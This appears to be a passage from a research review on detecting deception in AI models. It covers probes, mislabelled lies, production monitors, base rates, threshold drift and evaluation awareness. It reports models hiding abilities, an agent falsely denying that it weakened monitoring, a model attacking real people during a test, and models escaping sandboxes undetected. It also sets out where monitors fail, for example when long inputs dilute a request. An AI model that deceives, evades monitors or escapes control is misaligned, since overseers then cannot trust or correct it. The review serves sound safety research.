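*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tries something similar without probes, by training an add-on that makes fine-tuned models report what they have learned. The paper tests one version, trained on seven kinds of behaviour, on two models that hide their abilities and that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the add-on, these models reported some form of underperformance more often than any model without that behaviour, but they did not describe their specific behaviour. The training data included other underperforming models, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to new models than of transfer to a new kind of deception.

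A detector can also avoid learning a model's style by comparing the model only with itself. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking one question in several wordings. A model that lacks an ability should fail in a consistent way, but a model that is faking the weakness has to choose how to look weak each time, and those choices may not agree. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the method caught 67% of cases at a 5% false positive rate.

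### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods assume that the examples labelled as lies are lies. Smith and colleagues give three reasons for doubt.

A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to an opossum that plays dead when threatened. Researchers can test whether the deception is deliberate by changing what the listener appears to know or believe and seeing whether the model adapts.

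The model may also be treating the prompt as fiction. If so, its false statements, like an actor's lines, are usually not attempts to deceive. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions such as "I snap to attention". When asked who would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

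A prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona. A labelling rule that compares each answer with the model's answer in a neutral setting would label both the Qwen claim and the persona's false answers as lies.

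Invariance training can make this problem worse. Suppose every example labelled as a lie comes from a persona, but some personas sincerely believe what they say. Each environment has 100 labelled lies and 100 honest answers given without a persona.

| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled lies that are real lies | 60 | 90 |
| Measured accuracy of a perfect lie detector | 80% | 95% |
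| Measured accuracy of a persona detector | 100% | 100% |

The persona detector has the same relation to the label in both environments and makes no errors. The perfect lie detector seems to make errors, and its error rate changes between environments, so V-REx would penalize it. Ideal IRM would also reject it, because 29% of the answers it passes as honest are labelled "lie" in the first environment and 9% in the second. Both methods would therefore favour the persona detector. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their own labels on review, and they suspect that some of their detectors learned to spot a change of context in this way.

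### Checking what a model believes

Smith and colleagues examine several remedies and find that each leaves part of the problem in place:

- Researchers could label statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.
- They could rely on the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence, but this method labels any unstated deception as honest, and a detector trained on the labels may learn only to recognize stated plans.
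- They could train a known belief into the model, for example with invented documents that treat it as fact. They would then have to test whether the model holds the belief, which is no easier than testing any other belief.
- They could study agents, whose actions may contradict their words. This gives better evidence of belief, but realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the makers had checked only the models' behaviour. Self-reports are also unreliable in some models. When asked about behaviours it did not have, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many organisms, falsely reported having them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

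Their own remedy, checking the reasoning, is circular in a way they acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. A test set built this way contains only lies that some existing method can expose, so a detector's score on it may not carry over to lies that no method exposes. Using several methods to verify beliefs makes the labels more reliable, but it could also limit the test set to lies that are easier to detect.

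How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues' strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model has a hidden goal". Their weak hope is that it could be one useful tool among many in an audit. The strong hope requires verifying the model's beliefs, and they consider it well out of reach. For the weak hope, researchers can label harmful conduct, such as pursuing a forbidden task, without determining what the model believed. This removes the circularity, but a detector trained on those labels detects misbehaviour, so it may miss a lie from a model that has not yet acted on its goal.

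## Evidence from monitors in production

The most detailed public account of probes for live traffic comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built probes for Gemini. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of the model. These probes look for users who ask for help with cyberattacks, not for deception by the model. Security experts can usually label such a request from its text, whereas labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes. But many of the same shifts would affect a deception monitor, because its developers would also have to train it on a small sample of the traffic it would monitor.

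### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They used ordinary training, with no invariance penalty, and set every threshold on short prompts. The tests added conditions absent from training, including very long inputs, which they made by placing a request before, between or after code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

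The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged and the share of attacks that it missed.

| Monitor | Short harmless, flagged | Long harmless, flagged | Short attacks, missed | Long attacks, missed | Multi-turn attacks, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
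| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe misses almost every long attack because the average dilutes a short request. An attention probe is meant to reduce this problem by giving each token a learned weight:

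score = Σ aⱼ·sⱼ / Σ aⱼ,

where sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its weight. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens with a weight of 1,000 each, and every other token has a weight of 1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request has 91% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it has 1.1%.

The rolling attention probe computes the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, so text outside the window cannot dilute a request inside it. It caught 97% of the long attacks even though its training data contained no long inputs. An attention probe trained on long inputs did about as well, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

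Other shifts remained difficult. The rolling attention probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations, and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. No monitor was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

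They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

A later monitor from Reflection AI covers the model's conduct as well as the user's requests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe that carries information forward from one token to the next. They trained it on over a million labelled chunks of agent transcripts, some from real deployments. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

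Part of the probe's lead over the text monitor may come from the labels. A language model labelled the chunks for both training and testing, so the probe could learn that model's labelling patterns, while the text monitor could not. Alfano and colleagues also used the same system to generate the training and test attacks, which makes the result weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar attacks.

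Deception monitors could use the two-stage design and the rolling window, which would help detect a single false sentence in an agent's long transcript. The Gemini probes' error rates do not apply to deception detection, because those probes read only the user's input and would not detect a lie in the model's answer.

### When deception is rare

Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive, and a monitor catches 73% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. The Apollo probe performed about this well on role-play lies after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold.

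| Responses | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only one alarm in 138 is genuine. If π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the share of lies caught and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Catching every lie would barely help, since only one alarm in 101 would then be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0073%. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need to test the detector on about 41,000 honest responses and get no false alarms, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 3/n when a detector raises no false alarms on n honest responses.

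Counting alarms would not reveal the lies either. The 100 lies would add about 72 alarms to the 10,000 expected from a million honest responses, but that number typically varies by about 100 by chance. The example may also overstate how well probes detect lies, because they did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie.

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. If it catches 90% of the lies sent to it, flags 1% of the honest responses and makes errors independently of the first, 66 lies and 100 honest responses remain flagged. In practice, the errors may coincide, for example if both monitors flag fiction as lying.

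McKenzie and colleagues point out that if a second monitor checks each flag before anyone acts, a false alarm from the first monitor only uses extra computation. The operator can then accept a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. The researchers' probes caught many more of the high-stakes conversations at those rates than at lower rates. At 20%, the second monitor would have to read about 200,000 of the million responses.

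Developers also have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would still count as much as about 1,000 false alarms under this weighting, because harmless prompts would outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1.

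### Threshold drift

A false positive rate applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on. One of the linear probes that Kramár and colleagues tested uses the highest moving average of its token scores. At the same threshold, it flagged 1% of short harmless prompts, 14% of long ones and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The last figure appears to come from only 61 conversations, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

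Length alone can raise the rate when a probe uses its highest score. If each token independently has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, a harmless input of n tokens triggers an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a 0.00001 chance of exceeding the threshold, a probe that uses the maximum token score will flag 1% of harmless prompts at 1,000 tokens and more than 99.9% at 900,000. Real token scores are correlated, so the increase is usually smaller. But one of the Gemini probes that used maximum scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones.

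The subject of a conversation can also shift the scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for honest answers and 3 for lies. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, and a new kind of traffic then shifts every score by the same amount.

| Shift in all scores | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
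| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |

An operator would notice the large number of alarms in the last row but might see the low number in the first as a good sign, even though the monitor there misses most lies.

The ordinary traffic that a lie detector monitors includes stories, jokes, code and role-play. Some earlier honesty classifiers mainly separated factual recall from other tasks. If its threshold was set on factual questions, such a classifier could flag a novelist's or a programmer's conversations even when the model is honest. Adding fiction to the training data, labelled as honest, could reduce false alarms on stories but not on code.

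An operator can correct the false positive rate without labelled lies by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of unlabelled traffic. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, lies make up at most 1% of the responses above that threshold, so it flags very close to 1% of honest responses. Setting a separate threshold for each product or type of conversation would prevent much of the drift. The operator would still not know how many lies the new thresholds catch, and adjusting them would not help a probe whose scores no longer separate lies from honest answers.

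### Refitting on a few examples

Developers can collect labelled examples after the shift and refit the detector instead of training for invariance. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then trained them further on examples from the datasets used for testing. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the mean AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped even when 256 new examples were available.

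An operator looking for deception is unlikely to have 16 confirmed cases but will have plenty of honest responses. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with two tasks: detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark. They kept only examples for which the model appeared to know the correct answer.

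They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). For linear probes, they weighted the examples so that both classes had equal total weight. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts 350 times as much as an ordinary one.

The table gives the average change from using the extra negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

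| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, trained on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, trained on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

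Adding negative examples helped most when positive examples were scarce. Having GPT-4o mini write one extra example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the real examples. Generating ten or twenty for each real one made the probes worse, possibly because they began to learn GPT-4o mini's writing style.

These results support refitting only when the few examples come from the setting where the detector will run. In the first four rows, training and test data come from the same dataset. The last two rows involve a shift from emails to text messages, where the extra negatives gave no clear benefit. The MASK results are also uncertain because a model playing a role may not be lying at all.

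If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, reviewers reading at random would have to check about 100,000 responses to find ten lies. They would have to check only about 1,380 if they read just the responses flagged by the monitor with a 73% catch rate. But the monitor already catches lies like those ten, so refitting on them might do little to help it catch the 27% it misses.

Incidents can supply examples that the monitor missed, and refitting the monitor on them can prevent the same failure from recurring. One such example is the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring, and developers could replay its situation to collect more. They can't do this for a kind of deception that nobody has noticed. Invariance training is meant to prevent the monitor from missing deception the first time.

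### Evaluation awareness

Developers usually validate a detector on tests they designed, and models increasingly recognise such tests. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, creates a distribution shift between validation and use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

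*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored, so a monitor's presence can change the data it reads.

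A detector could learn evaluation awareness as a spurious feature. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and mistakes 1% of ordinary conversations for tests. The developers collect lies from tests and honest answers from ordinary traffic. On this data, a detector that responds only to evaluation awareness catches 96% of the lies at a false positive rate of 1%. In deployment, it would catch about 1% of lies, assuming the model lies equally often whether or not it suspects a test.

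Adding honest answers from the same tests would expose the problem, because the detector would flag 96% of those too. Training across many tests would not expose it, even with an invariance penalty, because awareness of being tested would accompany the lies in all of them. Ordinary traffic would remove this correlation, but it contains few labelled lies.

A model's awareness of being tested can also change which lies appear in the tests. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test will lie less in tests, and the remaining lies may come mostly from prompts it treats as a game. Developers would then be measuring the detector on a different kind of lie from the one they care about.

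A model can also misjudge whether it is in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the situation in which the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that ignored misconduct whenever the model believed it was in a simulation would miss such cases.

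Activations can reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge then scores each one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic has also studied the effect of suppressing such signals. Researchers could use the same intervention to check whether a deception probe's scores change when the model no longer represents the situation as a test.

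Another problem for text monitors is that models now need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Activation probes don't depend on written reasoning, so they are now a more attractive complement to text monitors. However, training a model against a detector may change the signal the detector relies on.

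AISI also tested a monitor that saw only the model's actions. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try to escape from a simulated sandbox in 64% of episodes. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all episodes. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

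### Deception probes in use

Companies and governments already use AI models to monitor other models (METR, *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026), but these monitors typically read actions and written reasoning. Even for text monitors, published error rates need careful interpretation. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI formerly used in production ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how the researchers produced the test examples.

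Much less is public about activation probes for deception. Google and Reflection AI have described probes for cyber misuse, and Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness in audits, not live traffic. No developer appears to have published the catch rate or false positive rate of a deception probe on real users' conversations.

Practical obstacles may explain part of this. Most tools for reading activations were built for research and do not run inside the software that serves models to users, according to *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which presents an open-source library that does. Probes need not slow a model much. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on an extra processor, their model produced text 0.6% more slowly for 64 simultaneous users. Developers may also be running deception probes without disclosing them, since publishing a monitor's weaknesses could help people evade it.
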